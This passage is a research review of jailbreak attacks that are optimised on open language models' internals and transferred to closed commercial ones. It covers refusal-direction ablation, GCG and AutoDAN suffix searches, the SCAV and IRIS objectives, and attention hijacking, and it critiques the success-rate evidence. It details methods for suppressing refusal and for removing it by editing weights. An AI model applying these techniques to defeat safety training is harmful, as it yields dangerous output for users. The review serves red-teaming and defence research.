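# Jailbreaks designed from the internal mechanisms of open models and transferred to closed commercial models

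## How refusal works inside a model and how attacks carry over to another

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Users wrote the first ones by hand, and by 2023 researchers were generating them automatically. Most automatic methods score candidate texts by the model's output. A smaller group measures something inside the model, such as a pattern of activity that accompanies refusal, and searches for text that weakens it.

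A search of that kind needs a model whose internals the attacker can read. Companies keep the internals of the best-known commercial models secret, so the attacker prepares the text on a freely downloadable model and then tries it on the commercial one. Researchers disagree about how much access to the first model's internals helps when the text has to work on a different model.

### Training a model to refuse

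A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, chooses one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The first and longest stage of training, on a very large body of text, teaches the model only to continue text. The resulting model, called a base model, may well continue a question with another question, and it does not refuse harmful requests.

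Developers turn a base model into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good reply, which for a harmful request is a refusal. In preference optimisation, the developer collects judgements on which of several replies is better and trains the model to make the preferred kind more likely. The usual forms of preference optimisation are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation both shape the model's replies without specifying an internal rule for refusing, so researchers have to work out afterwards how the model gets from a harmful request to a refusal.

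A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers and keeps a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, at every token position. The vector begins as a code for the token itself, and each layer adds to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position is called a residual-stream activation.

Part of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the prompt. For each position, a head computes attention weights that sum to one and determine how much it takes from each available position. If a prompt contains a harmful request followed by other text, the weights at the last position show how much of the head's input comes from the request and how much from the rest.

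Anyone who downloads an open model can record all of this. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change any later number in the model's computation, and edit the weights, the learned numbers that define the model. A closed model is available only through its provider's interface, which hides the weights and activations. The attacker can send text and read the reply, but doesn't know what standing instructions or filters the provider has added. The attacker therefore prepares the text on an open model, called a surrogate model. A transfer attack is a text prepared on one model and applied unchanged to another.

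### The refusal direction

Most of this work builds on an internal signal identified by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They had first tried to trace refusal component by component, but reported in a post previewing the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, that they found the rough outline of a circuit and learned little from it. They moved to a simpler hypothesis, that very different harmful requests all produce one shared signal and that the model refuses once this signal is present. If so, erasing the signal should stop refusals, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

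To find it they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the formatting tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They then subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H}\mathbf{x}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B}\mathbf{x}(t)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the activation at a given layer and position when the model processes instruction $t$. The vector $\mathbf{r}$ is the refusal direction.

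Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful requests give (5, 3) and (7, 5), with mean (6, 4). Two harmless ones give (2, 1) and (4, −1), with mean (3, 0). The refusal direction is the harmful mean minus the harmless mean, (3, 4). Its length is 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose a new request has activation (5, 5). Its component along the refusal direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The harmful mean has a component of 6.8 and the harmless mean 1.8, so the new request looks like a harmful one. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 5) erases the signal, leaving (0.8, −0.6), whose component along the direction is zero. Adding (3, 4) to a harmless request at (3, 0) inserts the signal and moves the activation exactly to the harmful mean.

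Each layer and token position in a model yields its own candidate vector. Arditi and colleagues considered only vectors that caused refusals when added and barely changed the output on harmless instructions when removed. From these, they chose the one whose removal most reduced refusals on a separate set of harmful instructions. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the first word of a stock apology.

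The researchers found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning and others through preference optimisation. When tested on 100 harmful instructions, all the models refused less often once the direction was removed at every layer and token position. For Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B replied to a question about the health benefits of yoga by saying that the information could be dangerous.

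The refusal direction seems to exist before a model is trained to refuse. Arditi and colleagues extracted the direction from chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models. In all four pairs they show, the base model's activations already expressed it strongly on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. Fine-tuning apparently connected this existing signal to refusal. This is one reason they are cautious about the name, since the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or might not match any concept people have a word for. They also say that the finding may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

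With an open model, an attacker can stop here. The same team made the removal permanent by editing the weights, for under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edited models lost less than 1% on average on general benchmarks, except on a test of truthfulness, where they did consistently worse. How often an edited model complied could still depend on its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of requests without a system prompt and only 22.6% with its default one.

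None of this can be done to a closed model, where the attacker can't edit anything and the operator writes the system prompt. But a piece of text that has the same effect on the signal as the edit might carry over. Arditi and colleagues found such a text for the smallest of their models, Qwen 1.8B. They generated 100 adversarial suffixes, which are strings appended to a harmful request. They optimised each suffix for a single request, but one worked across many, which makes it a universal suffix.

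They then ran the model on 128 harmful instructions, each on its own, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. With no suffix or a random one, the activation at the last token aligned strongly with the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment dropped until it closely resembled that of harmless instructions. They also identified the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the request in the prompt, but the adversarial suffix shifted much of their attention to itself, and their contribution to the refusal direction shrank.

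This explanation suggests two things an attacker could deliberately target, the refusal direction and the attention, but it rests on one suffix and one small model. The paper attributes this limit to the difficulty of finding suffixes that work across prompts and transfer across models. It also notes a conflict with earlier work on Vicuna 13B, which extracted a direction for harmfulness and found that adversarial suffixes left it nearly unchanged. Both results could be right if a model represents harm and produces refusals through partly separate signals, in which case an attacker would have to target the right one.

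### What a suffix search optimises

The suffix on Qwen 1.8B came from a method that never looks at the refusal direction. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, had introduced it the year before, and its objective became the standard one. The attacker fixes an affirmative opening, a short phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it, and looks for the suffix that makes this opening most likely. In symbols, the search minimises

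$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(y_i \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the tokens of the opening. If the opening had three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their product would be 0.36 and the loss about 1.02. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to begin that way.

Zou and colleagues used the opening as the target in place of the harmful answer because a harmful request has many possible answers, none of them the single correct one. An answer to one request would also be useless as a target for a suffix meant to work on all of them. They hoped that a model that began by agreeing would go on to give the harmful answer.

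A model that starts by agreeing often goes on to comply. But the loss covers only the first few words, so it can be low even when the attack fails. The model can agree and then change course. The suffix can also displace the request, so that the model agrees to something else, which is why the target phrase restates the request. Or the model can comply but give an answer that doesn't work. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one of the models edited by Arditi and colleagues didn't refuse, but its recipe was based on baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt.

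Optimizing an attack for longer on open models can make it transfer less well to commercial ones. As Zou and colleagues ran their search, the loss on the open models fell steeply and then flattened. Success on the commercial models rose over the first half of the run and then declined, although the loss got no worse. The decline came because the later steps were fitting peculiarities of the open models.

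Their search procedure, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches over the individual tokens of the suffix. At each step it uses gradients to estimate which single-token swaps would lower the loss, tests a sample of them by running the model, and keeps the best. The objective doesn't favour readable text, so the resulting suffix is usually gibberish, which a filter that flags improbable strings catches easily.

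Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed *AutoDAN* to avoid that weakness. (Zhu and others gave the same name to a different method.) AutoDAN searches over the wording of whole prompts. It starts from a jailbreak that a person wrote, has a language model produce variants, and then evolves them by swapping sentences between the better-scoring prompts and replacing words with near-synonyms that have scored well. The resulting prompts stay readable, but AutoDAN scores them as GCG does, by how likely the model is to begin its response with an affirmative opening.

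GCG and AutoDAN can produce different texts, but both use an output-level objective, which depends only on the model's output probabilities or the text it generates. A mechanism-guided attack instead takes its objective or search signal from activations or attention. For example, it may reward a suffix for lowering the component along the refusal direction. It can keep the search method of GCG or AutoDAN and change only how it measures progress.

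### From one model to another

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, and the choice can change the rate considerably. For example, a list of refusal phrases would count harmless instructions for a baking-soda bomb as a success because they contain no refusal.

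Zou and colleagues started the interest in transfer. They used 25 harmful requests to optimise suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open chat models, then tested the suffixes with 388 other harmful requests on five commercial models of the time. The table gives their reported success rates in per cent.

| Closed model (2023) | Request alone | One suffix, from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
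|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column uses best-of-N scoring, which counts a success if any one of N attempts works, and people tend to remember its figures. Scoring was even more generous for PaLM 2, because the team sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The single-suffix column is closer to what one transferred text could do. Its results were still striking in 2023, because nobody had optimised the suffixes against these models. The attacks worked most often on GPT-3.5, possibly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and hardly ever on Claude 2.

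In a smaller experiment in the same paper, one author took the requests for which the suffixes had failed on GPT-3.5 and reworded them by hand, with 30 seconds for each. GPT-3.5 then complied with nearly all of them. Some of the success that the table attributes to optimisation may therefore be possible with quick manual rewording alone.

All five models are no longer current, and doubts about the claim came early. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, reran GCG with the same combinations of surrogates and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. To make the measurement stricter, they judged replies with a safety classifier instead of the phrase list and reported the rise in attack success rate over the same requests without the suffix. The baseline matters because Koala-7B, one of the models they studied, gave harmful replies to 32% of the test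 requests with no attack.

Transfer was inconsistent. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on three models that had gone through preference optimisation (Gemma-7B, Llama-2 7B and one version of Starling-7B). Optimising suffixes directly on resistant models did not help much. On Llama-2 13B, it raised the attack success rate by an average of 4 points. Suffixes also did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, although the two models are closely related. Each search could run for up to 24 hours, which was already beyond the means of an average attacker, according to the paper.

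Models with only supervised fine-tuning were much easier to attack. For example, Meade and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-2 on the chat version's replies. The copy refused almost as reliably as the original, giving harmful replies to 0.2% of requests on average across five benchmarks, yet GCG succeeded against it within the first few steps of the search. A model can therefore learn to refuse without becoming hard to attack. Vicuna, the surrogate used for many of the 2023 results, belongs to this easier group, as does the Qwen model on which Arditi and colleagues found their suffix.

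Meade and colleagues replicated a subset of Zou and colleagues' original results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They do not accuse Zou and colleagues of a mistake. They put little weight on either commercial model, because the provider might have patched it and because they could not see what filters or instructions surrounded it. A patch is quite possible, since Zou and colleagues had shown OpenAI their preliminary results before publishing. In the 2024 paper, Meade and colleagues dispute that GCG reliably finds transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes exist. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), has a milder title and calls the suffixes "not consistently transferable".

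These failures have two possible explanations. The affirmative opening may be a poor target because it is too specific to one surrogate, and a signal closer to the cause of refusal might then produce texts that transfer better. Or the models may simply differ, in which case understanding the surrogate better would only improve the fit to the surrogate. Beating plain GCG would not settle whether internal knowledge helps, since an attacker on a closed model can also reword by hand, or query the target and adjust. A mechanism-guided attack should be compared with the best attack made without internal knowledge, to see whether it succeeds more often on a closed model or takes less effort.

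## The case that refusal directions make transferred attacks stronger

Most of this case comes from two papers. Each takes an existing search method and replaces its objective with one computed from an open model's activations. Both papers report that the resulting text works more often on OpenAI's models than text from the same search when the objective is to make the model begin its reply affirmatively.

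### A probe in place of an affirmative opening

In *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) first criticize GCG and AutoDAN for relying on the probability that a model's answer will begin with the attacker's affirmative opening. They argue that this probability is a poor guide to whether an attack will work, because a model that complies often begins with other words.

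For a better guide they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Theirs computes

$$P_{\mathrm{m}}(\mathbf{e}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{e} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is the activation at one layer and $P_{\mathrm{m}}$ is the estimated probability that the model registers the instruction as malicious. Training on labelled malicious and safe instructions sets the vector $\mathbf{w}$ and the number $b$. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{e} + b$ comes to 2, for example, the probability is about 0.88, and if it comes to −2, about 0.12.

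The vector $\mathbf{w}$ works much like the refusal direction, but it is perpendicular to the boundary that best separates malicious from safe instructions, so it may differ from the direction between their averages. Xu and colleagues call their framework SCAV (Safety Concept Activation Vector). On Vicuna and Llama-2, the probe classified more than 95% of unseen instructions correctly from about the tenth layer onwards. It did much worse on Alpaca, which had no safety training. This seems to conflict with what Arditi and colleagues found, that base models already contain the refusal signal, although the two teams used different models and measures.

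With an open model, an attacker can push the activation itself across the boundary. When Xu and colleagues did this to two Llama-2 models, they got useful answers to between 92% and 98% of harmful requests. A closed model accepts only text, so they also searched for an attack prompt $S$ that minimises

$$P_{\mathrm{m}}(\mathbf{e}_S)\,\lVert \mathbf{e}_S - \mathbf{e} \rVert$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ is the last-layer activation for the request alone and $\mathbf{e}_S$ is the activation once the attack prompt is there too. The first factor falls as the request stops looking malicious to the probe. The second is the distance that the prompt has moved the activation, and keeping it small should prevent garbled replies. Suppose one prompt brings the probability down to 0.1 and moves the activation by 20 units, and another brings it down to 0.05 but moves the activation by 60. Their scores are 2 and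 3, so the search prefers the first. (Taken literally, a prompt that changed nothing would score a perfect zero, but a search that starts from long hand-written jailbreaks is unlikely to end up there.)

Xu and colleagues used AutoDAN's genetic search to optimize prompts for this objective on two Llama-2 models, then tested them on the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the percentage of the 50 requests in each test that got a useful harmful answer. AdvBench is the request set that Zou and colleagues released with GCG, and StrongREJECT is a later set designed to expose jailbreaks that produce empty answers.

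| Surrogate | Attack | AdvBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | GCG | 2 | 16 |
| Llama-2 7B | AutoDAN | 26 | 18 |
| Llama-2 7B | SCAV | 52 | 20 |
| Llama-2 13B | GCG | 0 | 10 |
| Llama-2 13B | AutoDAN | 24 | 16 |
| Llama-2 13B | SCAV | 60 | 22 |

On AdvBench, the probe at least doubled AutoDAN's success. On StrongREJECT, it added one success out of 50 requests with the smaller surrogate and three with the larger, which could easily be chance. More than half of the answers that SCAV obtained from GPT-4 contained repetition, inconsistency or vague passages. GPT-4 also judged how useful the answers were. Its ratings agreed with people's 87% of the time, but that check used replies from Llama-2. For the prompts prepared on the 13B model, the share of AdvBench requests that got any relevant answer is reported as 48% in one table and 66% in another.

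SCAV supports this position with a plausible method and one large gain. It doesn't explain why a signal measured in Llama-2 should matter to GPT-4, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Why suppressing refusal might generalise

In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) turned to the refusal direction after an unexpected result. They used plain GCG to make one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests, then tried every suffix on every request. On Llama-2, the suffixes worked on 34% of the requests they were made for, but the best single suffix worked on 88% of the 50 requests. Some suffixes that worked very widely failed on the request they were made for.

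Part of this is luck, because the best of 50 variable results will look good, and Huang and colleagues confirmed that restarting the search gives very different suffixes. But if a suffix fails on the request it was optimized on and succeeds on dozens of others, its success can't depend on one particular opening. Huang and colleagues suggest that it turns off refusal in general. If so, optimizing for an affirmative opening targets refusal only indirectly, and a search that targets refusal directly should find such suffixes more reliably.

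Targeting the refusal direction may also help an attack transfer, because all safety-trained chat models refuse, whereas a given affirmative opening may suit only the surrogate. If the models refuse through similar internal signals, text that weakens the signal in one should often weaken it in others. The search is also less constrained. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a GCG variant of this kind in which the model doesn't have to match a fixed reply, so any suffix that reduces alignment with the refusal direction will do.

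Some evidence for this comes from attacks that nobody designed to suppress refusal. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 ordinary GCG suffixes on each of four open models. They measured how far each suffix pushed the activation away from the refusal direction, and how often it worked on requests or models it wasn't made for. The suffixes that transferred were mainly those that pushed strongly away from the refusal direction. Movement at right angles to that direction mattered less, and its effect varied by model. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one barely predicted transfer.

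This is good support for the mechanism, but it is a correlation across suffixes on models of at most 13 billion parameters. Nobody outside the company that runs a closed model can check whether the push occurs there.

### The two terms of the IRIS objective

Huang and colleagues call their attack IRIS, for Inhibiting Refusals for Improved Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Suffix. It minimises

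$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -(1-\beta)\,\log p(y \mid q, x) \;+\; \beta \sum_{\mathbf{h}} \left(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}\right)^2$$

where $q$ is the harmful request, $x$ is the attack text, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two terms.

The first term, like GCG's objective, rewards text that makes a chosen reply $y$ likely, but Huang and colleagues choose $y$ differently. They erase the refusal direction from the surrogate's activations, have the edited model answer the request, and use its answer as $y$. The search then targets a reply the surrogate would give if it didn't refuse.

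The second term, the refusal term, takes the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token of the prompt, from every layer, and adds up the squares of their components along the refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, scaled to length 1. In the earlier two-number example, the average harmful request had a component of 6.8 and would add about 46 to the sum, while the average harmless request had a component of 1.8 and would add about 3. An activation with the signal erased would add nothing. Because the components are squared, weakening the signal where it is strongest lowers the term most, and pushing a component far below zero is no better than bringing it to zero.

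The search can use either GCG or AutoDAN. On the surrogate, Llama-3, most of the gain over plain GCG came from the refusal term. Plain GCG suffixes worked on 2% of the requests they were optimized for. Adding the refusal term while keeping the stock affirmative opening raised this to 50%, and further tuning combined with using the surrogate's own reply as $y$ raised it to 58%. Huang and colleagues also examined the activations and found that successful IRIS suffixes reduced the alignment of harmful requests with the refusal direction to nearly that of harmless ones.

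### Results with and without the refusal term

For the transfer test, Huang and colleagues used Llama-3 8B as the only surrogate. They made one attack text for each of 50 AdvBench requests, picked the one that worked on the most of those requests, and applied it to 50 other AdvBench requests. The target gave one reply to each request, with random sampling switched off. They scored the replies with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. The table shows success rates in per cent. The paper has no single-text GCG results for o3-mini.

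| Closed model | GCG | GCG with refusal term | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with refusal term | SCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 86 | 72 | 90 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 30 | 14 | 52 | 54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 22 | 60 | 86 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 22 | 56 | 76 | 60 |
| o3-mini | – | – | 28 | 66 | 40 |

The refusal term helped in all nine comparisons, with two quite different search methods, which is the strongest evidence that refusal directions make transferred attacks stronger. At least for these targets, knowing the surrogate better did more than improve the attack's fit to the surrogate.

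The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. Each rate rests on 50 requests, so a single request is worth two points. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN succeeded on 28 of 50 requests without the refusal term and 38 of 50 with it. If these were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{50} + \frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{50}} \approx 0.093$$

The 20-point gain on GPT-4o has a 95% interval of about 2 to 38 points (1.96 standard errors either side), so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly twice the figure in the table. The same calculation gives about 21 to 55 points for AutoDAN on GPT-4 and 20 to 56 on o3-mini, so those gains are more clearly above zero.

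The samples aren't independent, because both attacks used the same requests. A paired test would be more appropriate, but it needs the result for every request. Huang and colleagues report paired tests only for IRIS against SCAV, and one of these is hard to believe. It shows a significant advantage for IRIS on GPT-4 (p = 0.013), but in the main results SCAV leads on that model, 54% to 52%.

These intervals also don't account for luck in the search. Each rate comes from the best text in one batch of 50, and the best text in another batch might have done better or worse. Huang and colleagues showed how large this effect is for plain GCG by restarting it with ten random seeds, but I would want the same test for the main comparison.

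 Without it, a few points either way mean little.

Much of the attacks' success also came from choosing the best text. When Huang and colleagues used each text only on the request it was made for, plain AutoDAN succeeded on 2% of requests on GPT-4o, and the version with the refusal term succeeded on 54%. Choosing the best text from each batch raised these rates to 56% and 76%. This selection, which needs no access to a model's internals, reduced the refusal term's advantage from 52 percentage points to 20.

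The attack may need access to the target. The paper defines the best text separately for each pair of surrogate and target, which suggests that the target's replies to the first 50 requests were used to choose it. Elsewhere, the paper counts only one reply per test request as what the attack needs. If the target's replies were used to choose the text, the attacker must query the closed model many times before the single attempt that the table scores.

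The choice of surrogate matters too. A plain GCG suffix made on an early Mistral model reached 92% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, higher than a suffix made on Llama-3 using GCG with the refusal term. But plain GCG suffixes from five surrogates never got above 10% on GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, so a better surrogate would probably not have made plain GCG match GCG with the refusal term on those models.

Huang and colleagues then used HarmBench's 200 requests and its judge to test the texts they had made with AutoDAN and the refusal term. The last column uses best-of-N scoring over all 50 texts.

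| Closed model | One text | Any of 50 texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 26 | 58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 83 |
| o1-mini | 43 | 71 |

The attack carries over to requests from a different source. However, the test did not include plain AutoDAN, so the rates don't show how much of this transfer is due to the refusal term. The rates also depend on the judge. When Llama Guard 2 scored the single-text replies, the rate fell from 73% to 58% on GPT-4o mini and rose from 26% to 32% on GPT-4.

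Huang and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds because Llama Guard 2 misses some harmful replies, especially in foreign languages. Their examples suggest that it also flags some harmless replies as harmful. In one, o3-mini confidently describes science-fiction technology when asked for a machine that extracts information from people's minds. In another, a DeepSeek model's reply is unrelated to the request, though this may be a misprint.

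### Objections from the same data

The most successful version of IRIS isn't fully automatic, because it uses AutoDAN, which starts from a jailbreak that a person wrote. This starting prompt seems to contribute more than the refusal term does. On GPT-4o, plain AutoDAN reached 56%, while GCG with the refusal term, which doesn't start from human-written text, reached 22%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the dependence. It weakens any claim that internal knowledge can replace human ingenuity, but it doesn't account for the gain from the refusal term, since AutoDAN had the same kind of starting prompt with and without that term.

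A more serious problem is that the IRIS runs changed the target as well as the refusal term, using the surrogate's own reply in place of a stock opening. The new target made a small difference on Llama-3, but nobody tested the two changes separately on a closed model. Huang and colleagues also tuned IRIS on Llama-3 and ran the rival attacks largely as their developers released them. The appendix lists five times as many search steps for the paper's own attacks as for the AutoDAN baseline, though that figure may apply only to the GCG version. A clean test would change only the refusal term. It would also include an attack that suppresses refusal without a refusal direction, by making refusal phrases less likely in the output.

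SCAV matches or beats IRIS when the attacker may try all 50 texts. It reached 92% on GPT-4o, against 86% for IRIS, and 80% on o3-mini, against 78%. This is evidence against IRIS's particular design more than against the general position, because SCAV also takes its objective from activations. Plain AutoDAN reached 70% and 38% on the same two models. But on GPT-3.5 Turbo, AutoDAN equalled IRIS at 96%, so the refusal term did not help an attacker with 50 tries on that model.

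A different team ran SCAV from a different surrogate, so its single-text results are a useful check on those of Xu and colleagues. SCAV did far better than AutoDAN on GPT-4 (54% versus 14%), slightly better on GPT-4o and no better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. An internal signal can evidently help a lot on one model and hardly at all on another from the same company.

Huang and colleagues also attacked two open models with a defence called circuit breakers, which retrains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when that activity leads towards harmful output. On the defended Mistral model, adding the refusal term to AutoDAN lowered success from 70% to 56%. With 50 requests, this drop could be chance (the 95% interval runs from a 33-point loss to a 5-point gain). On the defended Llama-3, the refusal term raised AutoDAN's success from 34% to 46%, which could also be chance. GCG with the refusal term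 beat both versions of AutoDAN, with 90% success on Mistral and 74% on Llama-3. The search method that worked best on ordinary models was therefore not the best on these defended models.

The last objection concerns how much the interpretability itself contributes. If attacks transfer because their designers understand the surrogate, a more detailed picture of its internals should make a better attack. Huang and colleagues tried this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active on harmful requests but not on successful attacks or contrasting requests, then searched for text that made those features less active.

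The table compares success rates in per cent for suffixes made on Llama-3 with GCG as the search method.

| Signal | On Llama-3 itself | Transferred to Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 50 | 8 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 16 | 20 |
| Both | 30 | 32 |

In their main text, Huang and colleagues call the sparse autoencoder version consistently weaker. It was much weaker on Llama-3 but did better on Llama-2, where the combination did best. The Llama-2 results, in the second column, are the relevant ones for a transfer attack. These are small numbers from one pair of related open models, and Huang and colleagues report no such test on a closed model. Still, the result weakens the case for refusal directions less than their summary implies, and it suggests that the signal that works best on the surrogate need not transfer best.

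### Newer models

All the closed models in these experiments are now old. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 workshop version of the IRIS paper by Huang, Shah and colleagues, already reported the same single-text results for the four GPT models. The 2025 version added o3-mini. Neither the SCAV team nor the IRIS team reports a test on Claude or Gemini, and nobody appears to have published a test of either attack on the closed models of 2026.

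Later comparisons leave the question open. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 19 attacks, but not IRIS or SCAV. On GPT-4o, transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests, compared with 7% for the plain requests with the same number of tries. On Claude Sonnet 4, the suffixes did no better than the plain requests (2% against 5%), so an attack that adds a refusal term to GCG would be building on a method that almost never succeeds on that model.

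Some text prepared on open models still jailbreaks newer closed ones. *JailBound* (2026) reports average transfer rates from an open Qwen model of 33% on GPT-5.1, 18% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 48% on Gemini 3 Pro. These rates don't show what a refusal term would add, and they may not hold for the successors to those models.

The nearest recent test of the idea is Akar's (2026) bachelor's thesis on small open models, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*. Akar computed the activations that result from subtracting the refusal direction, then searched for a suffix that reproduces them. HarmBench's classifier judged this successful on six of 22 harmful requests on Gemma-2 2B, compared with three for plain GCG, and on nine on Qwen3 1.7B, compared with eleven for GCG. Neither difference means much with so few requests.

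To measure how well the suffix could have done, Akar also subtracted the refusal direction directly from Gemma's activations, without a suffix. This got harmful answers to only half the requests. The same method worked much better for making Gemma answer in German, where adding the corresponding direction succeeded on 90% of prompts and the suffixes on 87%. A suffix can therefore reproduce the effect of an internal edit quite closely, but in this experiment the edit it was meant to reproduce often failed to overcome refusal.

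## The case for attention patterns as a target

Added text can affect how a model processes the rest of a prompt only through attention, because no other part of the model moves information between token positions. If a suffix weakens the refusal signal at the end of a prompt, some attention heads must have carried its influence there. Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix on Qwen 1.8B and found that it drew attention away from the request and towards itself. Other teams have since looked for the same shift in other attacks and tried to produce it deliberately.

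Pu, Li and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Feint and Attack* that attention is a good target because it works in much the same way in most language models. The numerical scale of activations, by contrast, can vary a lot between models, so a measure based on activations may not generalise.

### Attention during a jailbreak

*AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) tracked attention in Llama-2 7B while GCG was improving its suffixes. Attention to the suffix increased with the success rate, while attention to the request and the system prompt mostly fell. It concluded that the suffix distracts the model from the two parts of the prompt most likely to make it refuse.

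Pu and colleagues found a similar pattern across five other jailbreak methods on two Llama-2 models. They measured the average attention to the verbs and nouns in the harmful request. The method that left the most attention on these words succeeded on 14% of requests, and the one that left the least succeeded on 76%. The other three had success rates in between, which were higher for methods that left less attention on these words.

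The length of the prompt could explain some of this. Attention weights sum to one, so any added text takes some attention from the request, even if it is useless as an attack. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, ran GCG on four open models with a suffix of fixed length, which separates the effect of length from the effect of the tokens chosen. They compared attention to the request with its level without a suffix. On Gemma-2 9B, the median ratio across attention heads was about 0.8 with the starting suffix and about 0.3 with the optimised one. Length can account for the fall to 0.8, but the further fall to 0.3 came from the choice of tokens.

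They also tested AutoDAN and an attack that fills the prompt with example conversations. When they replaced random parts of the attack text with a placeholder, attention returned to the request and the attack worked less often.

### Suffixes that dominate the context

The most detailed study is *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025). They tested 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2 2B, each optimised for a single request, on 741 harmful requests. They define a suffix's universality as the share of requests on which it works. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

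In a test on 1,000 successful jailbreaks, blocking attention to the suffix from the formatting tokens just before the reply, where Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction, made almost all of them fail. Blocking attention to the suffix from the reply's own tokens had much less effect.

To check whether the blocked jailbreaks had failed only because the affirmative opening was missing, Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the opening themselves and repeated the test. For most suffixes, blocking attention at the formatting tokens still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks. They also copied the output of the attention layers at those tokens from a successful jailbreak into a failed one for the same request, and most of the failed attempts then succeeded.

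These results are stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and success, because they come from changing the model's computation. They show that the suffix has to act through the formatting tokens, but not whether it works by drawing attention away from the request or by adding something of its own, since blocking the suffix also returns its share of attention to the rest of the prompt.

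To measure how strongly each suffix acts, Ben-Tov and colleagues used a dominance score:

$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{\mathbf{y}_{\text{suffix}} \cdot \mathbf{y}}{\lVert \mathbf{y} \rVert^2}$$

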